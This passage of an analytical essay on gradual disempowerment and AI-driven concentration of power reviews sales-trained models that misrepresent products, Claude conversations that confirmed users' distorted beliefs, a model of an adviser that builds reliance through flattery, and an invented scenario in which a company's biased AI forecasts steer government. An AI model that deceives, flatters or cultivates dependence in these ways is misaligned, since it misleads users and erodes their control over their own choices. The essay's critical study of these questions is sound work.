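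The abstract makes the tradeoff between sales and honesty look worse than the detailed results do. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different kinds of training. The training that gave Llama the 6.3-point gain raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. The 14% rise was from 2.3% to 2.6% of pitches. Qwen's pitches became more misleading but sold hardly any better.

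These low rates also make it unlikely that deception produced the success. After the second kind of training, only about three more of Llama's pitches per thousand were misleading, yet its win rate was almost six percentage points above even. Unless GPT-4o missed many misleading pitches, most of the improvement came from something else, perhaps livelier writing. A company that removed the false claims might have kept nearly all of its advantage. The result therefore supports the worry that developers unintentionally encourage dishonesty when they reward only success, but gives little support to the stronger claim that honest competitors cannot survive.

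El and Zou also showed pairs of Llama's product descriptions to people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases. They ran no such test for elections or social media. Neither the people nor the simulated readers had to live with their choices. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product information didn't mention silicone. A real buyer could return the case, leave a bad review or complain to a regulator, and El and Zou note that such a claim may be illegal in the United States. The experiment included no returns, reviews or courts, so it cannot show how far they would restrain a whole market.

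### What people already hand over

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, AI models read and sorted the conversations. The study looked for three ways a conversation could weaken a person's control over their own life: distorting their beliefs about reality, leading them to leave moral judgements to the AI, or leading them to leave it decisions that depend on personal values. In some conversations, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that government agents were stalking them. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages for users to send, with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them.

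Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. Signs of actual harm were rarer still. Users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and in 0.018% they had acted in a way that did not reflect their values, such as sending a message and then regretting it. Sharma and colleagues consider these figures lower bounds because people who regret following advice may never go back and tell the AI.

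Users' ratings are more relevant to gradual disempowerment than these rates are. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Ratings were well below average when users had left an action or a moral judgement to Claude and showed signs of regret. But users who had adopted distorted beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they did not know anything had gone wrong and so, like the lottery players in Skinner's example, saw nothing to object to.

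A company could unintentionally make its models more disempowering by training them on such ratings. To look for this effect, Sharma and colleagues had Claude write 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts, then had an automated judge, of the kind Anthropic uses in training, choose the best answer to each. The chosen answers were about as disempowering as the average answer. The ratings give a reason to expect the effect, but the study does not show that training produces it.

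In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not determine why. The models, the people who leave ratings, or what those people are willing to tell an AI may have changed.

The measurements are also rough. The main classifier came within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a classifier that always assigned "mild" would be off by more than one level only for severe cases. Two of the researchers worked at Anthropic and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the group has ties to both sides of the question.

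Even perfect measurements of this kind would reveal little about whole societies. A person who thinks clearly can still lose her job and political influence to AI, and a man who lets a chatbot write his love letters may be an active trade unionist. Sharma and colleagues accept that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without the problems they measured, but they suggest one possible link. People who work with AI may outcompete people who work without it, and if their joint output reflects human values less well, so will a growing share of important work. Testing this would require comparing what the two groups produce and tracking which group wins more contracts.

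### An adviser whose influence grows with use

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, modelled how reliance on an AI might grow. His adviser can only talk, and the user is free to ignore it. In each round the user follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. The adviser's messages change ε for the next round:

ε(next) = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

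Here δ is the fraction of existing reliance that fades each round, and η is how strongly a message builds new reliance, for instance through flattery. The last term shrinks as ε approaches 1, because the user has less independence left to lose. If η is 0.1 and δ is 0.02 (invented values), a user who starts with no reliance follows the advice 10% of the time after one round and 19% after two, and the rate levels off at about 83%.

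Oberman then asked when an adviser that seeks approval would gain by building reliance. In his example, reliance does not fade. A message that builds it is slightly less helpful than a straight answer, so the adviser immediately loses 0.1 points of approval. The message also raises the user's reliance by about one percentage point, and because reliant users question answers less, the adviser gains 0.01 points in every later round. The adviser values each round 5% less than the one before it. The first such message therefore brings in about 0.097 points of later approval in a 15-round session, which is less than the initial loss, and about 0.102 points in a 16-round session, which is more.

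The adviser and its aims are the same in both sessions, but one extra round changes how it behaves, as the environmental view would predict. However, a company chooses how many rounds a session has, and it could choose 15.

Resetting the user's reliance on the adviser to its starting level often enough removes the adviser's incentive to increase it, and a fixed cap on the adviser's influence limits how much control the user can lose at any time. Neither measure undoes the effects of bad advice the user has already followed. Checking before release that each message can do only limited harm does not solve the problem either, because the possible harm depends on how much the user relies on the adviser, and that reliance grows later.

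The model assumes that reliance makes users more approving. The ratings that Sharma and colleagues collected fit this assumption but do not prove it, since people who already think highly of an AI may both rate it well and rely on it. The model also leaves out people who use advice to make better plans of their own, which is a large part of what good advice is for. It covers only a single relationship, and Oberman points out that the people who would have to cap AI's influence over a whole society are users of AI themselves.

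### Whether people would notice and correct course

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that accounts such as *Gradual Disempowerment* include only the feedback that makes matters worse. They describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although new technologies have usually provoked conflict and people have often changed how a technology developed. He thinks these accounts project present trends forward as if people's attitudes would stay the same.

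People also respond to what they expect. A sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI could lead to political upheaval before the technology arrives. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity". He concludes that a picture of smooth decline leaves out ways the future could branch or reverse.

This is a good reason to doubt any confident forecast of gradual decline, but conflict does not guarantee that most people will win. Expectations can also speed the process up. Students who expect no jobs may give up on training, and a government that expects its rivals to automate their armies may hurry to automate its own. Kulveit and colleagues did ask why people would not notice and stop the process, and replied that people would have to act through governments, markets and public opinion, all of which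 would be under pressure from those who gain from AI. To judge whether opposition would be strong enough, it helps to look separately at the people who might resist.

Owners seem well placed to object, because they can dismiss managers and want profits that they can spend. Christiano argued in reply to Critch that owners whose AI systems served them could ask those systems for warnings and for help in coordinating with others. This is a serious objection to the production web scenario, in which owners somehow fail to get good advice from very capable machines. But such help would protect only people who own a substantial amount, and most people live mainly on wages or pensions. Owners are also subject to selection, because the wealth of those who spend their profits on themselves grows more slowly than the wealth of those who reinvest everything, and the reinvestors come to own more of the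 economy. Good advice does not remove that pressure unless owners can make binding agreements with one another.

Voters may have more protection than the argument allows. Most pensioners no longer work or serve in armies, yet democracies spend heavily on their incomes and health care, partly because pensioners vote and younger people expect to grow old. Economic usefulness therefore cannot be the only thing that protects people. The comparison is less reassuring if nobody's work is needed. Today working taxpayers help to fund pensions, and human officials, judges and soldiers make sure that the loser of an election leaves office. A population that nobody needed would depend on AI companies for that funding and perhaps on machines to enforce election results.

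Many countries restricted child labour even though it was cheap and foreign competitors still used it. A country could likewise keep people in important jobs or tax AI heavily enough to support everyone. But a government might fear that using AI more slowly would leave it defenceless against its neighbours, a risk that banning child labour did not carry. The more military power depends on AI, the harder it becomes for one state to limit its use of AI on its own.

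Governments may also be slow to act. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, suggests that visible crises draw money and experts away from slow problems until an institution can no longer analyse the slow ones. In his simulation, institutions pass a point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 years if they adopt safeguards such as a formal way to contest decisions. These dates reflect the simulation's assumptions more than the behaviour of any real government. Some institutions, such as independent central banks, are designed to keep working on long-term problems when politicians are busy with other things. But the mechanism is plausible, and governments can easily put off dealing with a loss of influence that is spread over decades.

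Much depends on whether people act while institutions still need them. A general strike can force a government to negotiate if the strikers do most of a country's work, but it may hardly matter if they do 5% of it. People who act early can use their leverage to obtain lasting protection, such as part ownership of AI companies or a constitutional right to an income. If they wait, they will have to rely on existing protections and on the goodwill of those who could repeal them.

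Jedlička's case is therefore strongest if AI causes early and obvious harm, because large job losses would alarm people while they could still strike, vote and refuse orders. It is weaker if incomes rise throughout, because people may have no reason to revolt until most of them have lost the means to do so.

### Who profits

Saying that nobody intends an outcome can protect the people who benefit from it. Some companies sell the systems that replace workers, and their owners receive money that used to go into wages. Officials may welcome an automated civil service that never leaks. If such people block attempts to slow the process, calling it a drift makes their choices hard to see.

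Kulveit and colleagues accept that some people profit. They expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which is partly why they think correction might fail. They claim that nobody has to coordinate a seizure of power, and this can be true even if companies lobby a great deal. A company that campaigns against a tax on automation is trying to protect its profits and may not want anyone to be powerless, but its directors can foresee that people who lose their wages will also lose influence.

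For Lukes, that would be enough to make the directors powerful and answerable, provided they could have acted otherwise and doing so would have made a difference. Hayward would extend political responsibility to investors, customers and employers who adopt AI. Workers whose jobs are at risk may own shares in an AI company through their pension fund, so the same people will sometimes both profit and lose.

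Whether the profiteers explain the outcome and whether they deserve blame are separate questions. In the selection example, incautious firms end up with 90% of the industry. Suppose a parliament is about to require testing, and three of those firms defeat the bill by paying for a campaign against it. Then the decisions of a few identifiable people explain why the cautious firms kept shrinking, and different directors might have let the bill pass. If the bill instead fails because every country is waiting for the others to act first, replacing those directors would achieve little. Records of lobbying, donations and votes can help show which happened, so anyone who claims that the system alone is responsible should be willing to look at them.

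## How impersonal pressures and deliberate control strengthen each other

The three firms that defeated the testing bill could pay for their campaign because competition had already made them rich. Defeating it preserved the conditions under which competition favoured them. In cases like this, impersonal pressure and deliberate planning are stages of the same process.

Rose Hadshar expects something similar from advanced AI. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for 80,000 Hours in December 2025, she described three routes to extreme concentration of power. Some people may seize power deliberately. Others may become so rich that they can sway or bypass governments. And most people may become unable to work out what is happening, because events move too fast or someone is misleading them.

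She worries most about these routes in combination. In her profile of the problem for 80,000 Hours, she writes that whoever takes over a leading company or government can more easily grow rich and control information. Wealth, in turn, buys political influence that helps with a power grab, and confused people are slow to resist either a power grab or the concentration of wealth.

### Checks that weaken before anyone plots

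Suppose a plotter has to get past workers who might strike, soldiers who might refuse orders and judges who might notice in time. Each group has a 60% chance of stopping him, independently of the others, so he succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. If automation cuts the workers' chance of stopping him to 20%, his chance of success doubles to 12.8%. If all three groups' chances fall to 20%, his chance of success rises to 51.2%, eight times the original.

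These numbers are invented, and real checks depend on one another. Soldiers may be more willing to refuse an order to clear the streets if their relatives are among the strikers, so automating the factories could also weaken resistance in the army. Nobody in the example set out to weaken the checks, but exploiting their weakness still requires a plotter.

Hadshar told 80,000 Hours she suspects that power grabs will often come late, at the end of a "long, messy process". By then, a new kind of organisation might be running the country, and safeguards designed for today's government might not apply to it.

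The sociologist Michael Mann's division of power into ideological, economic, military and political sources helps to show what could change along the way. People can convert one source into another, as when a rich donor gains influence over a party, but the conversion is slow and unreliable. A billionaire cannot order a battalion to move, and a general may not know how to change what voters believe. Much of this separation exists because other people have to agree. For example, a rich person can raise an army or build a mass movement only if thousands of people join.

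AI could make it much easier to turn money into labour. Hadshar points out that a billionaire who wants more work done today has to find people with the right skills who are willing to do it. Organisations also become unwieldy as they grow. With AI, someone with enough computing power could run more copies of a system instead. Chips and electricity would still limit the number of copies, and other people's AI might work against that person, but money would buy labour far faster than it does now.

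Ordinary people's leverage may rise before it falls. AI may replace office workers long before it can replace electricians, whose wages would then go up. Hadshar thinks people could use such a period to strengthen their institutions. But many former office workers would presumably retrain for manual jobs, which would reduce what each electrician could demand.

### Confusion and reasons to centralise

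People can lose track of events without anyone deceiving them. Companies may earn more from AI that designs weapons or speeds up research than from AI that checks facts, so AI could change the world faster than it helps people understand the changes. Rich organisations could also buy better analysis than everyone else. Deliberate propaganda would then reach people who were already struggling to follow events.

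Qureshi doubted that AI would make misinformation much worse. She cited research by Hugo Mercier and others that found most people still get their news from trusted mainstream outlets and are hard to persuade of falsehoods. Hadshar replied that in future people will get their news through AI systems, because there will be too much to read without help. She was also less worried about the general public than about smaller groups that hold the powerful to account, such as journalists and judges. She accepted that AI could improve fact-checking enough to make misinformation a smaller problem than it is today.

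It is harder to explain why other powerful people would let this happen, since rival companies, rich families and most politicians would all lose influence if a handful of people took charge. Hadshar thinks they may struggle to distinguish ordinary lobbying from a permanent loss of power. They may also have less reason to resist, because anyone who owns shares or property could become very rich if AI raises the returns on capital. A plotter would normally have to bribe such people, but these gains could make much of the bribery unnecessary.

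A race with a foreign rival can provide a respectable reason to centralise control. Armies usually buy new technology slowly, which worries Hadshar because an army that suddenly hurries after years of delay will have had little practice in vetting AI systems. Fear of a rival can cause that kind of hurry. The Manhattan Project took only four or five years, partly because the Americans feared that Germany would build the bomb first.

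80,000 Hours describes an invented scenario in which a race leads to centralised control. In 2029 an American company called Apex AI automates AI research, with Chinese competitors only months behind. The government merges all American AI development under a council, and Apex gets three of its nine seats and supplies its security systems and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies pay most federal tax. When the president proposes to block a merger between Apex and a large rival, the council's AI-generated forecasts predict economic collapse and a Chinese victory, and the proposal fails. By 2035 the executives could take control openly but don't need to.

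The scenario gives a plausible order of events. Apex's executives do not start the race, but they gain their seats because of it, and their systems then help sustain the fear of China. The scenario is not evidence that this is likely, because it assumes that outsiders cannot detect the bias in Apex's systems and that competitors never catch up.

### The intelligence curse

Governments may lose their economic motive to look after citizens once AI companies supply most of their revenue. Hadshar and others call this the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse, in which some countries with large oil or mineral wealth tend to be poor or badly governed. A government funded mainly by oil likewise has little need for most people's work or taxes.

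The comparison with oil states could understate the danger. An oil state still needs some workers and has to plan for when the oil runs out, while an AI industry might need very few people and would keep improving. Unlike an oil field, an AI company may also be able to move its business abroad, so it might gain power over the government as well as over the people.

Research on oil gives the analogy some support. Ross (2013) reviewed the literature in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and concluded that there is robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer.

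Haber and Menaldo (2009), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, disagreed that oil makes states less democratic. If oil states are less democratic than others, the cause may be something else, such as their earlier history, so Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods. They found that growing dependence on resources was not associated with a loss of democracy or with less complete transitions to it.

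Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, reanalyzed the same data, which begin in 1800. They accepted that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but found a pronounced curse from about 1980. In their view, foreign companies had taken most of the oil profits until governments in developing countries took them over in the 1970s. Ranjit Lall, using a different method for missing data, also found the effect only after governments took control of their oil industries. His support matters because Andersen and Ross were partly defending Ross's earlier work. The result for the later period remains in dispute.

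Oil income can also fall. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, studied 36 countries whose production had passed its peak and found that 33 had become more democratic ten years after the peak. Part of this could reflect a worldwide trend, so the comparison with other countries is more informative. After 15 years, democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to other countries, and by about 20 points among larger producers. In terms of the substitution test, governments changed as their environment did, although some rulers will also have been replaced in those 15 years.

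If Andersen and Ross are right about the 1970s, oil began to protect rulers only after governments chose to take control of the profits, so that protection was partly the result of deliberate action. Later rulers inherited the income whether or not they would have made the same choice.

### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

People who fear an intelligence curse are often worried that democracies will decay, but the strongest finding in Ross's review is about the survival of dictatorships. This makes Norway an important case, since it stayed democratic after it found oil.

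Hadshar sees two possible explanations. Norway's institutions may have been strong enough to manage the money, in which case other established democracies might manage AI revenue too. Or Norway may never have depended on oil enough for the resource curse to affect it. By her rough figures, oil supplies about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue, compared with 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. We can't tell which explanation is right from Norway alone, because it has both strong institutions and the lower share. An old democracy that came to get 80% of its revenue from oil would be a much better test.

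Dictatorships also differ in how they spend their resource income. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per head between 1995 and 2014 and had each been under one ruler since the 1970s. Oman expanded its public services quickly, and child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109.

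Eibl and Hertog think rulers of oil states build welfare systems when they face a credible threat of revolt. If so, oil revenue removes one reason for rulers to look after people but leaves the threat of revolt, which Skinner would have called countercontrol. A ruler with an automated army might have neither reason to look after people.

### Ruling by arranging what people see

A controller can also shape people's behavior without giving orders, by arranging their surroundings and letting them respond. A government does this when it sells lottery tickets instead of raising taxes. The owner of a social network can do it by deciding how software ranks posts. Users see the posts but have little reason to think about the ranking.

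Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, measured how such a ranking affects political opinions. In the summer of 2023, X offered two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. The default feed used an algorithm to choose and order posts, including some from accounts the user did not follow. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each of them to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. X took no part in the study. Of the 4,965 people who completed it, about a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand.

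Among those 1,206 people, switching to the algorithm moved opinions to the right. About 25% of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also more likely to have a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky (41% compared with 33%). The shift on a combined index of political attitudes was 0.12 standard deviations, which is small for any one person but could matter across millions of users. Party loyalty and hostility between the parties did not change.

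Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect. People who had used the algorithmic feed before the study held much the same views whether they kept it or switched to the chronological feed.

Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason in the accounts that people follow. The algorithm showed more conservative posts and more posts by political activists, while the share from news organisations fell from 27% to 11%. People who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts would then appear in the chronological feed too. Switching off the algorithm therefore could not undo the effect that the owner's choice of ranking had already had on whom users followed.

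This explanation is plausible but incomplete. People who had chosen the chronological feed before the study may differ from those who accepted the default, perhaps by wanting more control over what they read. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits, but could not rule out differences in personality. They also did not turn the algorithm on and later off for the same people, which would have tested more directly whether the change persists.

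The experiment also does not show whether Elon Musk, who had bought the company the year before, wanted this result. The algorithm favoured popular posts, and those it selected had on average nearly five times as many likes as posts in the chronological feed. A ranking designed only to hold people's attention might therefore favour conservative posts by accident. Gauthier and colleagues also cite earlier research which found that the platform's algorithm, introduced in 2016, already favoured right-wing content under the previous owners. Whoever sets the ranking can change people's opinions, but the study contains no evidence that anyone set it for that purpose.

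### Whether the two views exclude each other

Some users came to distrust Zelensky, and their feeds help explain this more than their characters do, as Skinner would have expected. To explain the feeds, we have to look at both the people who could have ranked posts differently and the advertising income that rewards them for keeping users on the site.

The two views are therefore compatible as accounts of how control works. A controller can act entirely through the environment, so someone may be in control even when nobody gave an order. The environment also affects the controller, so even when we know who made a choice, someone else in that position might have made the same one.

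They can still disagree about what to change. A new owner with the same business model would probably keep the tilt in X's feed if it results only from the pursuit of users' attention, but might remove it within weeks if it results from the current owner's politics.

### Whether "both" is too easy an answer

Hadshar wants researchers to consider structural forces and strategic actors together, and she wonders whether some structural forces might be worth treating as adversaries even though they have no intentions. A sceptic could object that answering "both" can never be wrong, because every large event has both personal and impersonal causes. But when Qureshi pressed her, she did choose. She worries more about a world in which powerful people actively try to concentrate power, and thinks that is probably the world we will get.

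The claim that the two mechanisms strengthen each other can be tested. If it is right, ambitious leaders and strong pressures should together produce far more concentration of power than the sum of what each produces alone, as at the invented company C. If ambitious leaders seized power just as often in countries that still needed their workers and soldiers, the pressures would matter much less than Hadshar thinks. The leaders would matter much less if power became just as concentrated in automated countries whose leaders tried to prevent it.

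The order of events would also help to distinguish the impersonal explanation from deliberate control. Taxes on companies now provide a little over a tenth of government revenue in the average rich country. If AI companies' share of revenue rose first, and successive governments of different parties then cut spending on schools and pensions, that would favour the impersonal explanation. If leaders took control of courts, election rules and the leading AI projects while they still depended on human taxpayers and officials, deliberate control would be the better explanation, at least for the early stages.

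Records could show whether a race was a reason to centralise or only a pretext. Officials might merge AI companies and say that a rival is only three months behind. If they believe this, they are responding to pressure, even if they are mistaken. If their own intelligence reports put the rival three years behind, they are using the race as an excuse.

Researchers could repeat the X experiment on several social networks whose owners have different politics but the same need to hold users' attention. The business model would be the more likely cause if all the feeds leaned the same way politically, while the owners would be the more likely cause if each feed leaned towards its owner's views and changed direction after a sale.

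## What happens when the person in charge is replaced

Few social networks have changed owners, but countries, companies and sports teams often replace their leaders. Economists and political scientists have used these replacements to estimate how much difference the person at the top makes.

Comparing results under one leader with results under the next is not enough to show whether the leader mattered, because conditions also affect who leads. American presidents are more likely to win re-election in a boom, and high growth makes coups less likely. If a recession brings down a government and the economy then recovers by itself, the new leader will look better than the old one even if neither made any difference.

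### Deaths as a natural experiment

When a leader dies in office from an illness or accident, the timing usually has nothing to do with the economy. The leader changes while the country's laws, rivals and resources stay roughly the same, which is close to what the substitution test requires. Researchers call this a natural experiment because the change happens by chance and they could not arrange it themselves.

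Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, applied this idea to economic growth. For each death they calculated:

change = average growth in the five years after − average growth in the five years before

They left out the year of the death and compared the change in growth with the same calculation for dates when no leader died. Growth can rise and fall a lot under a single leader, so a rise of three percentage points after a death is weak evidence that the change of leader mattered if such rises are common in that country. It is much stronger evidence if only one in 40 of the other dates shows a rise as large.

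Some deaths remove a good leader and others a bad one, so the rises and falls in growth tend to cancel out. The average change was only −0.1 percentage points. Jones and Olken therefore asked whether growth changed by an unusual amount in either direction.

### Fifty-seven deaths

Jones and Olken have data on 1,108 leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. They excluded the 28 who were assassinated, because a failing economy might provoke an assassination. Another 77 died of natural causes or in accidents, and 57 of these deaths were usable. Heart disease was the most common cause. The Australian prime minister Harold Holt drowned while skin-diving, and Don Stephen Senanayake of Sri Lanka died after falling from his horse.

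Mozambique is one of the most dramatic cases. Its economy shrank by an average of 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land. After he died in a plane crash in 1986, his successor moved towards free markets, multi-party elections and peace with the rebels, and growth averaged 2.4% a year. But a single case cannot show how much of the recovery was luck.

Luck plays a large part in growth. In these countries, annual growth had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 6 percentage points. Chance alone would give the five-year changes a standard deviation of about 3.8 points. The actual figure around the deaths was about 4.3. From this small difference, Jones and Olken inferred that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 points to annual growth. Over 20 years, that would make a country about a third richer than it would otherwise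 be.

If leaders made no difference, a result this strong would occur about 6% of the time on one of their tests and 2% on the other. They found no unusual changes when they moved the dates back five or six years, and earlier growth did not predict when leaders died. A sudden death might also disrupt the economy whoever takes over, so they tried leaving out the two years after the death as well. The estimated effect hardly changed, but one of the two tests no longer gave a clear result.

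### Shuffling terms of office

*Leadership or luck?* (Berry and Fowler, 2021) presents a test that uses every leader, however they left office. The test measures how closely changes in an outcome match changes of leader. It then shuffles the order of the leaders within each country, keeping the length of each leader's term the same, and measures the match again.

Suppose growth is 5%, 5% and 1% in three successive years, and leader A serves for the first two and leader B for the third. Their terms separate the good years from the bad one. If B had served first, A's term would have included a good year and the bad one, so the order of leaders would fit the growth figures less well. With only two leaders, the better fit of the real order could easily be a coincidence, but that is unlikely if the real order fits growth better than almost every shuffled order across many countries.

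For economic growth between 1876 and 2010, the real order of leaders fit the data better than all but three of 1,000 shuffled orders. A leader one standard deviation above average was again estimated to raise growth by about 1.5 points. Berry and Fowler attribute 24% of the variation in growth within countries to leaders, but the usual measure would give about 9%. In their simulations, they count a leader effect one-ninth the size of the random noise as a tenth of the variation, whereas statisticians normally compare the squares of the two sizes.

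The changes of leader in this test are less random than deaths, because leaders who do badly are more likely to lose office. Berry and Fowler found that this link between performance and losing office was weak. Growth one standard deviation higher reduced the chance of a change of leader the next year by 2.4 percentage points, from an average of 19%. In simulations with a link this strong and leaders who made no difference, the test falsely showed a leader effect 5.5% of the time, close to the intended 5%.

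Results for lower offices were mixed. American state governors seemed to affect tax revenue, federal aid and property crime, but not income or employment. Party differences did not explain these effects. Mayors had no detectable effect on any of six outcomes, including crime and public employment. Their actual terms seemed to explain 60.8% of the variation in local employment, but shuffled terms explained 60.6%. Miller used the same test in *Swineherds and Hogs on Ice* and found no evidence that the chief judges of state supreme courts affect how often their colleagues agree.

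### Chief executives and coaches

Berry and Fowler also tested whether chief executives affected the performance of nearly 600 large American companies, using nine measures such as investment, cash flow and return on assets. Only cash holdings gave a result that would occur less than 5% of the time by chance. If chief executives made no difference, nine independent tests would still produce at least one such result 37% of the time. Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar had earlier reported that executives had substantial effects on the same measures, but Berry and Fowler argue that methods like theirs can mistake a company's existing trend for its leader's effect.

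The test can detect leader effects when they are large enough. It found that coaches affected winning in American professional baseball, football, basketball and ice hockey, and in college football and basketball. The test also used more data on chief executives than on world leaders, so a lack of data doesn't obviously explain the difference between the two.

Even so, these results do not show that anyone could run a large company equally well. If boards choose people of similar ability, replacing one with another would change little, but replacing one with a random employee might be disastrous. The test also assumes that leaders affect results only while they are in office, so a chief executive gets no credit for research that benefits the company ten years later. None of the nine measures includes harm to people outside the company, such as the victims of an unsafe product.

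### Which leaders deserve the credit

Even if leaders matter, it can be very hard to tell the good ones from the lucky ones. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) estimated the contributions of about 650 national leaders who had served at least three years. They could confidently distinguish only about 45 of them from zero.

Average growth during a leader's time in office is a poor guide to their effect on growth. In simulations where Easterly and Pennings knew each leader's true effect, this average was typically wrong by 3.2 percentage points. Assuming that all leaders were equally good gave a typical error of only 1.5 points, and their best method reduced it to 1.3. Most leaders don't stay long enough for good and bad luck to even out. If they stay for decades, it is hard to separate their influence from the country's.

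Seretse Khama, the first president of Botswana, had the highest estimated contribution. General Raoul Cédras, who overthrew Haiti's elected president, had the clearest negative one. Foreign governments responded to the coup with sanctions that crippled Haiti's economy, so the damage depended on their decisions as well as his.

Easterly and Pennings measure leaders against others from the same country, so they credit a country's institutions if its leaders are consistently good. This is reasonable when the institutions select the leaders, but it assumes part of the answer to the dispute between the two views.

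Their results count against trying to solve the problem of control by finding a better controller. Foreign donors sometimes support an autocrat because the economy is growing, but they may be rewarding luck. Sports have clearer goals and weekly results, yet Berry and Fowler could not statistically distinguish any professional football coach from an average one on the first four seasons alone, which is too long to wait when judging a ruler who may cancel the next election.

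### Autocrats and democrats

In Jones and Olken's data, the effect of leaders on growth appeared only in autocracies. Among 29 autocrats, a leader one standard deviation better than average added about 2.1 points to annual growth. After the deaths of 22 democratic leaders, the changes in growth were no larger than chance would produce. Among autocrats, the effect appeared in the nine who ruled without political parties, with no sign of it in the 15 whose countries had them.

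These groups are small, and finding an effect in one but not the other does not prove that they differ. On the usual statistical assumptions, if leaders mattered equally in both groups relative to chance, samples of 29 and 22 deaths would still produce a gap as large as the one between autocrats and democrats more than one time in ten.

Larger samples give partial support. Berry and Fowler found little sign of leader effects in 35 countries that were always democracies. The evidence was stronger in 29 that were always autocracies, and strongest in 89 that switched between the two. *Shrinking dictators*, an earlier version of a study by Easterly and Pennings, found that leader effects varied at least as much in democracies as in autocracies, but the 2020 version found more variation in autocracies. They also found that growth in autocracies is so erratic that an autocrat's effect is no more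 likely than a democrat's to be distinguishable from random variation.

Growth also differs among autocracies. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) compared growth across eight sets of economic data and eight definitions of autocracy. Whenever autocracies did worse than democracies, the shortfall was concentrated in personalist regimes, where power rests with one person rather than with a party or other institution. Dictatorships with stronger institutions grew about as fast as democracies. This fits the results for autocrats with and without parties, but the study did not use random changes of leader, so poor growth may have helped to produce some of the personalist regimes.

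### Assassins who missed

A second natural experiment bears more directly on who holds power than growth does. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009) compared assassination attempts that killed a national leader with attempts that failed, between 1875 and 2004. Attempts are not random, but whether they succeed can depend on luck. In 1939, for example, Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb went off near where he had been speaking. The working paper covered 298 attempts, 59 of them successful, according to Reason's *Kill Joy*.

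A country was 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy in the following year if an assassination attempt killed its autocrat than if he survived, and such moves tended to last. According to a History News Network headline, a Harvard economist says assassinations have little effect in democracies.

If no killing ever prevented a move towards democracy, the autocrat's death led to such a move in about 13 cases out of 100 and made no difference that year in the other 87. Part of the gap between successful and failed attempts may come from the failures, since a ruler who survives may use the attempt to justify arresting opponents. The comparison measures the effect of a successful attempt relative to a failed one, which is not quite the same as the effect of quietly replacing the ruler.

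### Checks, selection and the means to rule

Skinner expected a new ruler under the same conditions to govern much as the old one had. These tests suggest that changing the leader makes little difference to economic growth in democracies, but does make a difference in autocracies without parties. How much it matters who is in charge therefore seems to depend on the environment. The invented care homes showed a similar pattern, where it mattered which carer was on duty only when the chance of an inspection was too low.

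Democracy could produce this pattern in two ways. Courts and legislatures may prevent leaders from doing much harm, or voters and parties may choose leaders who are so similar that replacing one with another changes little. Berry and Fowler favour neither explanation. A country with strong checks can survive a reckless president, but in a country that relies on selection alone, a reckless president could do as much damage as an autocrat, so it would make sense to ask "Who is to control?" before every election.

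Leaders also need the means to carry out their plans. Jones and Olken found no clear leader effect in the poorest third of countries, even among autocrats, and suggest that weak state institutions may have limited what those rulers could do. Rulers with obedient AI would no longer need officials and soldiers who might refuse orders, so past leaders may be a poor guide to how much difference future ones could make.

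### Effects that outlast the leader

A dictator can tighten his hold on a country whether its economy grows or shrinks, so a study of growth may miss the change that matters most. Jones and Olken also found that inflation changed after autocrats died, but they found no unusual change in armed conflict. They warn that wars may be too rare for 57 deaths to reveal an effect.

A change of leader also reveals less about who caused a concentration of power when that person entrenched it more completely. Suppose a founder abolishes elections, fills the army with loyal officers and dies 20 years later. If his chosen heir governs in the same way, comparing the years before and after the death would suggest that the founder did not matter, though he may have mattered enormously when he built the system.

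These studies also compare a leader only with his actual successor, who often comes from the same party, family or army, and not with everyone else who might have taken power. If the two leaders are similar, each could have a large effect on the country, but replacing one with the other would not show it.

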